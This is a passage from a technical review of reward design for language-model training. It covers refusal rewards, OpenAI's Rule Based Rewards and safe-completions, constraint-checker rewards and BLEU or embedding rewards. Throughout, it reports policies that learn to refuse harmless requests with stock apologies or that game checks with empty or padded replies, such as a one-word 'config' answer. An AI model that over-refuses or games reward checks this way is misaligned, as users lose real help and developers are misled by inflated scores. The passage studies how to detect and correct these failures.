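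In another experiment, a language model with access to the image judged whether a reply's claims matched it. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker.

### Rewarding one exact sentence

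Yao and colleagues also tested how quickly a policy learns template refusals, where it gives the same short refusal to every request. They gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and 1 point for any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot". Every other reply lost a point, and replies over 15 words lost more. The score did not depend on the prompt's risk, so a policy that refused everything in those exact words earned the highest reward.

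They compared GRPO with two related algorithms on models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. RLOO compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies in its group, without dividing the difference by the spread of the scores. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a different cap on each update.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes |
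| DAPO | 67.2%, 48.5% and 45.5% as size increased |

These rates can't approach 100%, because a stock refusal is a correct response to a risky prompt. Replies to harmless prompts worsened most. After training with RLOO, the 8-billion-parameter model gave worse replies to these prompts than before in 86.1% of cases.

RLOO reacts more strongly because, unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose one reply in a group of eight uses the exact sentence and scores 5, while the others score −1. Its advantage is 6 under RLOO but about 2.6 under GRPO. If the sentence were worth 500 points, its advantage under GRPO would still be about 2.6.

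Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a developer doubts the reward, but its advantage may come only from slower learning. At the smallest size, GRPO was the slowest of the three algorithms to raise the reward, and all three made just two passes through 500 prompts. All three were rewarded for the same sentence, so longer training might close the gap.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

A reward that uses no keywords can still teach a model to refuse everything. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons, and the resulting policy refused every harmless prompt in their test set.

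The problem arose because only a third of the examples for harmless prompts included a poorly rated refusal. As a result, refusals appeared in the reward model's training data as good responses three times as often as bad ones. The safety examples caused the problem even though they made up only 1% of that data. Mu and colleagues corrected the problem by adding badly ranked refusals by hand, and used the corrected version in their later comparisons.

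Their alternative, Rule Based Rewards, starts from a written policy that assigns each request one of three responses:

- a hard refusal, with a short apology, a statement that the model can't help, and little else;
- a soft refusal, for users at risk of self-harm, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help;
- compliance, for harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

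The researchers broke this policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user's values" and "contains disallowed content". A grader reads the prompt and the reply and answers yes or no to each statement. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1, written φᵢ for statement i. Combinations of statements also define five classes, from ideal to disallowed, whose probabilities serve as additional features. The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

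R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c),

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness and each wᵢ is a weight.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. These typically included an ideal reply, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one. For every pair in which one reply should outrank the other, the fitting procedure minimizes the hinge loss

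max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a preachy one scores 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the better reply leads by a full point. The procedure therefore makes the rules just strong enough to outweigh the helpfulness model's score when that model scores a dangerous answer higher. Weights chosen by hand generally produced more over-refusal.

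Each response type has about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type are enough. The main human labor was labeling 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

### How well it worked

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first used only the helpfulness data, the second added human safety labels, and the third added the rules instead. Members of the research team rated the replies without knowing which model had produced them. In a separate test, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 evaluated replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

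| Training | Not unsafe (human raters) | Not over-refusing (human raters) | Not unsafe (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Training with the rules scored 2.7 points lower on safety than training with human labels, and 12.3 points higher on harmless prompts. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an operator minds each unsafe reply. The researchers' summary score, the harmonic mean of the two human ratings, weights both equally and is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for human labels.

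On the same measure, the model with no safety data scores 95.8, which is within the margin of error of the best result. The separate test distinguishes those two models more clearly, and it is closer to an independent check because Llama Guard 2 played no part in training. The human raters knew OpenAI's policy well, so they were good judges of whether the model followed it, but their ratings are weak evidence of whether outsiders would approve of the policy.

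The study's automated results are weaker evidence because they rely on the grader's answers to the same statements that the reward used, although the test prompts were new and the fitted weights played no role. On these measures, the rules raised safety by 7.0 points over the helpfulness-only model, compared with 3.6 points according to the human raters. The two tests used different prompts, so the shared statements may not explain the difference.

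Other abilities stayed mostly the same. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 74.4% with the rules and 75.9% without them, a gap close to the margin of error. Scores on three other benchmarks changed little. All these results are averages over five checkpoints near the end of training, so they don't show what would happen in a much longer run.

### How accurate the grader has to be

The grader's average accuracy rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest model through 68% and 75% to 94% for the largest. These figures come from the hand-labeled replies that the researchers also used to refine the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new replies may be lower. The largest grader was right 98% of the time about whether a reply stated an inability to comply, but 83% of the time about whether it fully answered the request.

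A grader can have high accuracy even if it has learned nothing. For 13 of the 21 statements, the accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to between 98% and 102%, as they would if one always answered yes and the other always answered no. For example, on whether the reply stated an inability to comply, one was right 6% of the time and the other 94%.

The more useful measure is how often the combined reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one. With the smallest grader, this happened in 5% of comparisons for requests that called for a hard refusal and in 33% for harmless requests that the model should have answered. With the largest grader, the rates were 0.3% and 1.5%.

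The policies trained with each grader showed the same imbalance. Safety stayed about the same whatever the grader's size, but over-refusals became less common as the grader improved. With small graders, the policy mainly learned to refuse.

Mu and colleagues also varied other parts of the method on a smaller model:

- Raising the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to harmless ones made the model safer but increased over-refusal.
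- Skipping the stage in which the model first imitates ideal replies led to more over-refusal. Keeping that stage but dropping the rules improved safety less than the full method did.
- Removing the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts increased over-refusal slightly.
- Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points.

The last result suggests that developers can use the rules to correct an overcautious reward model without collecting new labels.

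### From separate statements to whole policies

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considered it well suited to clear rules but harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a different, two-stage method for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before replying. In the first stage, a model receives the relevant safety policy with each prompt and writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by a reply. The trainers then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and reply, so that it learns what the policy contains. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policy. OpenAI reported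 that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the method's effect.

Here the grader applies a whole policy at once. Mu and colleagues had split their policy into statements because language models rated replies less accurately against a long document. Graders that reason before answering may have reduced this problem. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a policy-reading classifier that OpenAI trained by rewarding agreement with human experts. OpenAI says conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better.

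The essay *On Deliberative Alignment* objects that this approach has the model judge its own outputs and treats safety as not technically breaking written rules. The first objection is serious when the policy and its grader miss the same errors, so it matters that OpenAI used outside reviewers to test its next method.

### Safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) begins with a failure of refusal training. Someone asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but gave a one-line refusal to a blunter request for the same details. It was responding to the apparent intent of the request, although the danger lay in the information.

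Their method keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, with changes, and replaces the reward. One model scores how safe the reply is, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores how helpful it is, h, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining why and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product

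r = h × s.

Some invented scores for a dangerous request show the effect.

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Full dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A template refusal earns very little on any prompt, so the policy gains little by falling back on one. If the reward added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the template refusal would get 1.1, barely more than the dangerous answer's 1.0. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying, which is that a reply with a minor violation can win if the violation makes it helpful enough. This may be why Yuan and colleagues saw a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. They argue that the additional failures were probably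 less severe.

A controlled test compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A language model graded the replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and stayed similar on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a stock refusal the lowest score and gives higher scores to the explanations and alternatives that the reward also favors.

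The human evaluation is therefore more informative. Outside reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and rated a third fewer of the new version's replies as clearly unsafe. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

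The same reviewers preferred GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, to o3 by similar margins, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues' grader classed 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to these prompts more helpful and no less safe.

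*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on giving explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### Why the two cases ended differently

Yao and colleagues trained fairly small models on images with a deliberately skewed reward, while OpenAI trained much larger models on text with rewards it intended to work. Model size probably explains some of the difference, since hacking fell as models grew, even under the worst reward. The experiments within each study help separate the other causes.

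How the reward treats refusals of harmless requests matters most. The outcome-only reward penalized them only half as heavily as answers to risky requests. OpenAI's first reward model barely penalized them because its training data contained too few bad refusals. The policy then refused everything, even though no keywords were involved. Rule Based Rewards fixed this by fitting the weights until a good answer outranked a refusal. The training prompts also included as many harmless requests as requests that called for a hard refusal, and some of the harmless ones were chosen because they resembled dangerous ones.

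A reward also has to distinguish good answers from bad ones. On a harmless prompt, the outcome-only reward gave 1.5 points to any reply without a refusal phrase, right or wrong, and then deducted points for length. Yao and colleagues' second reward added a crude comparison with a reference, which reduced hacking. OpenAI kept a separate helpfulness score to judge answer quality, and over-refusals rose slightly when Mu and colleagues removed it.

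OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards score disallowed content separately from the presence of a refusal, so a response that apologizes and then gives dangerous instructions is still marked down unless the grader misses them. But the grader's mistakes affect training. With the weakest graders, the method pushed the policy toward refusal, much as the keyword reward did.

None of these measures determines which ambiguous requests a model should refuse. Rule Based Rewards require someone to decide in advance how the model should respond to each kind of request. Safe-completions depend less on those decisions being exactly right, because the model can answer the harmless part of an unclear request and leave out dangerous details.

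## Program checks of form and of similarity to a reference text

Besides detecting refusal phrases, a program can count sentences, look for required words, check a format, and measure how closely a reply resembles an approved reference text. Checks of form take little compute and are rarely wrong about what they test. But when used as training rewards, they have made models obey more constraints while answering the actual request worse. In recent results on general questions, rewarding similarity to a reference has worked better than its poor reputation suggests.

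### Training on length, keywords and format

People often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a term the reply must include. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to obey conditions of this kind. They took requests from an existing dataset, added up to six constraints to each, and wrote a short program to test each type of constraint. A reply's reward was

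r = Σ wᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if the reply meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is a weight. GRPO then trained the policy on this score.

The researchers built IFBench to test whether the skill carried over to new constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that the training never used. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 44.6% on IFBench, up from 25.5%. On IFEval, an older test whose constraint types were part of the training, its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by one to two points. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to general requests, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

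For example, one prompt was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of "interview", and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeatedly printed the required words in bold instead of working out the price.

### Higher scores and emptier answers

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how much this training lowers the quality of replies. They used the same kind of data, about 95,000 prompts, and rewarded each reply by the share of constraints it met. They trained five setups: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that took no part in the training,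 rated how well each reply answered the request, from 1 to 10.

Across the five setups, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while quality fell in every setup, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. The largest gains in constraint satisfaction and the largest losses in quality both came on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the untrained models. Replies to those prompts also became much shorter. One task was to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The starting model gave a short explanation rated 7. After training, the model's whole reply was "config", which passed the check and was rated 1.

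Some loss of quality may be unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, which almost guarantees a bad recipe. But unavoidable loss can't explain most of what Yoon and colleagues found. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points when a reply met the constraint both before and after training, even though the earlier reply shows that the constraint did not require a worse answer. When training turned a failed check into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points.

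Released models can also satisfy a constraint while answering poorly. When asked to answer a question using exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." Three language-model judges gave this reply an average quality score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint. IFBench gives full credit for such replies, and the testing company Artificial Analysis uses only IFBench's constraint score to rate instruction following. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers.

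The open OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers released models from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers. RLVR also trained the later models on other tasks, so these pairs alone don't prove that the constraint reward caused the decline, but the controlled training runs make that much more likely.

### What the checker leaves out

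Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the reply. A good reply should be probable given both the request and the constraints, and

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x).

The checker measures only the first factor, the chance that the reply meets the constraints. The second factor is how natural the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. "Config" does very well on the first factor and very badly on the second.

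An obvious fix is to add the second factor to the reward. The starting model can estimate it by assigning a probability to each successive token of the reply, given the request without its constraints. The average log probability, ℓ, is closer to zero when the reply is more predictable to the model. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1 × e^ℓ for replies that met at least one constraint.

This bonus produced repetition. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model without written reasoning, average reply length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. A language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times, so each further repetition raises the average. Quality fell to 1.91, below the 2.16 reached with the checker alone.

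The bonus was worth at most 0.1 points, and meeting every constraint was worth a full point. The bonus probably had such a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so when every reply in a group passes the check, even this small difference becomes a full-sized advantage.

### CALIF

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, called CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. It works as follows.

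1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with its constraints and once without them.
2. The same model scores both answers given the request alone. The score of the constrained answer, ℓ₀, becomes the lower bound, and the score of the unconstrained answer, ℓ₁, becomes the upper bound.
3. During training, the starting model scores each new reply in the same way.
4. A reply below the lower bound keeps its ordinary reward from the checker. A reply between the bounds gets 0.1 extra if it meets at least one constraint. A reply above the upper bound gets nothing.

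If the bounds come out in the wrong order, replies up to ℓ₁ keep the checker's reward and replies above it get nothing.

Suppose the bounds for a prompt with one constraint are −1.6 and −0.9, and three replies all meet the constraint. An empty reply like "config" might score −5 and receive a reward of 1.0. A proper answer that scores −1.2 receives 1.1, and a repetitive reply that scores −0.4 receives 0. The lower bound gives real answers a higher reward than empty ones, and the upper bound keeps repetition from raising the reward.

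Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model show that each bound matters.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without its lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without its upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
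| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. It kept the quality that ordinary training lost, but achieved only about 43% of ordinary training's gain in constraint satisfaction. It adds little computation, requiring two answers per prompt in advance and at most one additional pass through the starting model for each reply.

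Whether higher constraint satisfaction is worth the loss in quality depends on the use. A developer whose software rejects badly formatted output may accept the loss, but only if the replies still contain something useful. CALIF at least offers a better trade-off than a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model. When Yoon and colleagues raised that penalty until quality returned to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.00, less than a point above its starting level.

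The improvement also extended beyond the trained constraints. On three other benchmarks, which grade replies against detailed criteria, models trained with CALIF beat their starting versions on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 for models trained with the checker alone.

CALIF still leaves an incentive to give empty answers, because an empty reply that meets the constraint earns far more reward than a good answer that misses it. Quality still fell by 0.28 points where training had turned a failure into a pass. The method also depends on the starting model, since both bounds come from that model's answers. If the model already refuses a harmless request, the bounds will be based on refusals, and a helpful answer may look too unlikely to earn the bonus. For refusal and tone, CALIF would therefore be better at preserving good habits than at correcting bad ones.

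### Adding a second judgment

Two earlier remedies bring in another model to decide whether the reply answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences. If V is the checker's reward and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or below;
- V if the reply meets no constraint.

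The threshold of 7 was roughly the reward model's average score. With one constraint of weight 1, a good reply that meets the constraint earns 2, a poor reply that meets it earns 0.5, and a reply that misses it earns 0. Quality matters much more here than under CALIF, where it changes the reward by only 0.1.

After 1,100 training steps, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its starting score of 33.5 and well above the 21.3 scored by a model trained with the checker alone. On IFEval it scored 86.1, about halfway between the starting model's 81.1 and the checker-only model's 92.2. It is less clear how much the combined reward lowered performance on IFBench, where the model scored 30, because the paper reports 44.6 for checker-only training in one comparison and 30.6 in another. Gao and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to game a reward model if training continues long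 enough. Pyatkin and colleagues present the combined reward as a starting point for further work.

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as a grader to infer what the user wants and judge whether the reply provides it. A reply earns 1 if it passes this intent check and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise, so an empty reply that satisfies the format earns 0. Training with a 32-billion-parameter grader raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's IFEval score from 72.64% to 83.73% and left its average over 12 general benchmarks almost unchanged.

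Guo and colleagues wrote a separate set of prompts, which they call trip wires, to detect shortcuts. One is a request for a blog title wrapped in double angle brackets, with the format shown using the placeholder word "title". A model taking the shortcut copies the placeholder instead of writing a title. Other trip wires detect dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trip wires on which a reply contains a known shortcut.

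The intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came only from the constraint programs, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%, and a drift penalty did not solve the problem. A version without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval while hacking often, so it would have ranked very highly on the usual benchmark.

The trip wires never affect the reward, so the policy gets no benefit from avoiding them. This makes them more trustworthy than the training score, but they can only detect shortcuts that someone has thought of. A developer training refusals could monitor for stock apologies in the same way, using harmless prompts kept out of training.

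To compare CALIF with a grader, Yoon and colleagues tested two setups that gave the 0.1 bonus to replies a language model rated above average. These setups usually led to higher quality ratings than CALIF but fewer satisfied constraints. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, for example, the Tulu 3 model scored 5.43 for quality and 26.89 for constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 under CALIF. The grader had an advantage on quality because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. Even so, a capable grader is a reasonable alternative when a developer can afford to run one.

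### How BLEU scores a refusal

All of these remedies add some judgment of content to a check of form. A similarity reward relies on the reference text for that judgment. With the usual equal weights, the BLEU formula is

BLEU = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it, so repeating a matching word does not help. BP is the brevity penalty. If the reply has c words and the reference has r, then

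BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

A penalty lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the reference, so a reply half as long keeps only 37% of its score. Without this penalty, a reply of a few safe words could get a perfect score.

Suppose a user asks how to make explosives, and the reference is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with making explosives". The policy replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with forging passports". Both have nine words, so there is no brevity penalty. Seven of the reply's nine words match, as do six of its eight pairs, five of its seven triples and four of its six four-word sequences. The score is

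(7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.73.

The reply refuses something nobody asked for, yet it gets nearly three quarters of the maximum score. The stock refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request" gets the same score. A more informative refusal, "Making explosives at home is dangerous, so I won't explain it", gets zero under the basic formula because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

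The same formula gives almost no credit for refusing a harmless request if the reference is a full answer. Against a 100-word answer, the brevity penalty alone reduces a nine-word refusal's score to less than 0.0001. BLEU's weakness is therefore mostly limited to requests the model should refuse, where it favors standard wording over a relevant explanation. Longer, more specific reference refusals would help. If the reference took 60 words to explain the danger and suggest an alternative, the nine-word refusal could score at most about 0.003.

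### BLEU as a reward for general questions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested how well BLEU matches people's preferences, using 889 pairs of chatbot replies from which users had chosen a favorite. Several strong language models wrote reference answers to the same prompts. With five references, the reply with the higher BLEU score was the user's favorite 74.2% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model matched users' choices 76.7% of the time. For a 27-billion-parameter one, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results. The longer reply was the favorite 65.1% of the time, so length alone could account for most, but not all, of BLEU's advantage over chance.

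Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough for over 72% agreement, while one from a very small Qwen model led to 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer reply. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look different. The test also provides little evidence about refusals, because Chang and colleagues dropped any prompt that one of their reference models had declined to answer.

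They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on the 5,000 of 50,000 prompts for which the starting model's replies had the lowest scores. Each prompt had one reference. People wrote about half of the references in the larger pool, and language models wrote the rest. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of general instruction following, graded by a language model.

| Starting model | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model | Imitating the references |
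|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

Training with the BLEU reward came close to training with a reward model on two of the three models and did slightly better on Llama. Random rewards took the larger Qwen model only to 35.3 and lowered the smaller one to 25.8, so the content of the BLEU reward mattered. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. On an automated test of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model beat the one trained with a reward model on two of three question sets and matched it on the third.

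These are real gains, but the last column of the table weakens the case for reinforcement learning. Training the models to imitate the references for the same number of steps worked about as well as reinforcement learning for two models and better for the third. If a developer already has good reference answers, imitating them is simpler.

The BLEU runs also made only one pass through the data, so they don't show whether the policy would eventually find ways to raise its score without improving its answers. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the benefit depended on whether the references' style made them suitable templates, as well as on their quality. The references already in the dataset led to an average of 45.3, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were much longer than the others, led to 34.6, about where the model had started.

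### Word lists and disfluent text

A similarity reward that checks coverage without penalizing extra material can fail quickly. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions a person shows. The reward compared the model's list with human labels, using a chart of related emotions to treat synonyms as equivalent. Extra synonyms were not penalized, and each added word was another chance to match a label, so the model learned to produce long lists of emotion words.

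Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the human labels contained. With m words in the model's list and n in the labels, the three versions were

1/(m − n + 1), n/m, and log n / log m.

If the labels contain three words and the model lists six, the three penalties multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.5 and about 0.61. All three stopped the excessive lists. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a penalty and, in the same order, 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the penalties. Lian and colleagues preferred the two milder penalties because the strictest made the reward deteriorate during training.

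The benchmark used the same comparison as the reward, so the model that padded its answers scored highest. By that score alone, the penalties appeared to make the model slightly worse. This is the same kind of failure as the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-rule experiment, and it could easily happen with tone. A reward for including words from a list of warm expressions would favor a reply that crams in as many as possible.

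Rewarding word overlap has also damaged fluency. In the earlier experiments that Gehrmann describes, on tasks such as translation and summarization, researchers tried to limit the damage by combining the reward with ordinary imitation training or by adding handmade rewards. Chang and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger starting models, better references and improved training algorithms, which is plausible, but they did not test these explanations separately. Their results also come from questions with long, specific answers, which are harder to match with disconnected words than a short caption is.

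### Similarity of meaning

BLEU gives paraphrases low scores because they share few words with the reference text. An embedding model avoids this problem by converting each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

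Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used this score to train a Qwen3 model to translate Tibetan and write Tibetan headlines. After a short period of imitation training, they set a threshold τ at about the level of similarity that the model had already reached. A reply with similarity s earned

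R_sim = (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ, and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.5. The threshold prevents the policy from earning points for output that is merely on topic.

Their embedding model understood several languages, so a reply that mixed Chinese and Tibetan could still score well. They therefore added a program that checked which script the reply used. The total reward was 1.5 times R_sim, plus 1 if the language was consistent. They describe the language check as a hard constraint, but the formula makes it a bonus. A mixed-language reply with perfect similarity earns 1.5, more than the 1.45 earned by a consistent reply whose R_sim is 0.3. Multiplying the two parts would have given mixed-language replies no reward.

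The method preserved the model's Chinese reading ability better than imitation training did, scoring 5.15 points higher on one benchmark. Its headlines also had a 16.1% higher win rate when judged by language models, even though they shared fewer word sequences with the references. Comparing meanings has a clear advantage when the wording can vary but the meaning is fixed.

Choosing BERTScore over BLEU made little difference on general questions. Chang and colleagues trained one model with BLEU and another with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words in context. Both used five references per prompt, and each model averaged 44.2 on the study's benchmarks.

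Replacing similarity with a learned measure of quality would not necessarily be safer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained a reward model that told strong subtitle translations from weak ones with 99.5% accuracy. A policy trained on its scores learned to add material that was not in the original, and the reward kept rising. To fix this, they repeatedly retrained the reward model on the policy's latest translations. They also trained it to predict BLEU scores, because the repeated training had been unstable when it used quality alone.

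Another kind of similarity reward uses the probability of the reference answer. The policy writes some reasoning z, and a language model then calculates how probable the reference y* would be as the next piece of text. The reward is the average log-probability of its tokens,

(1/|y*|) · log p(y* | x, z),

where |y*| is the number of tokens in the reference. This differs from the likelihood bonus that Yoon and colleagues tested, which scored the policy's own reply. The reference is fixed, so the policy can't raise the score by making the scored text longer or more repetitive.

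The model can still be rewarded for bad reasoning if that reasoning makes the reference text more probable. Refusals are especially vulnerable to this because once the reasoning indicates that a refusal is coming, nearly every word of a standard reference refusal becomes easy to predict, whether the stated reason is right or wrong. The reward would therefore teach the decision to refuse more than the reason for it.

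### The evidence on refusal and tone

Yao and colleagues' image experiments include the closest test of a similarity reward on refusals. Their second reward combined a score for words shared with a reference text with new scores for refusal phrases. It did better than a reward for refusal phrases alone, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of similarity because the phrase scores also changed. Their reward for one exact refusal sentence was in effect a similarity reward with the same reference for every prompt, and it taught the model template refusals.

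Chang and colleagues counted refusals only as a side measurement, by looking for common refusal phrases. The larger Qwen model refused 2.3% of benchmark prompts after training with BLEU and 4.3% after training with a reward model. For Llama, the two rates were almost equal. The prompts were mostly ordinary requests, so these figures suggest that BLEU did not cause widespread over-refusal, but they don't show whether the models refused the right requests.

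None of the experiments with BLEU, emotion words or embeddings set out to train an assistant's tone, but Chang and colleagues noticed a change in tone after training with BLEU. The smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its replies with "Certainly!", although the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. They think the training amplified a tendency the model already had.

BLEU did little to discourage the habit because one word hardly affects the score of a long reply. Adding an opening word to a 300-word answer lowers the share of matching words by at most a third of a percentage point, but a reader may notice the word at once. Tone often depends on a few such words, so a reward averaged over the whole text gives a developer very little control over it.

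## Rubric rewards: grader errors and missing criteria

A grader with a rubric can judge meaning, which word matching can't. But the grader can give credit for something the reply doesn't contain, and the rubric can leave out something that matters. Researchers have measured both problems on medical and scientific questions. More accurate graders gave much less false credit, but the policies trained with them still wrote long answers that other judges usually rated worse than the base model's.

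### From criteria to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the method that many later studies build on. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a short list of criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded the replies of the model being trained.

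In what they call explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

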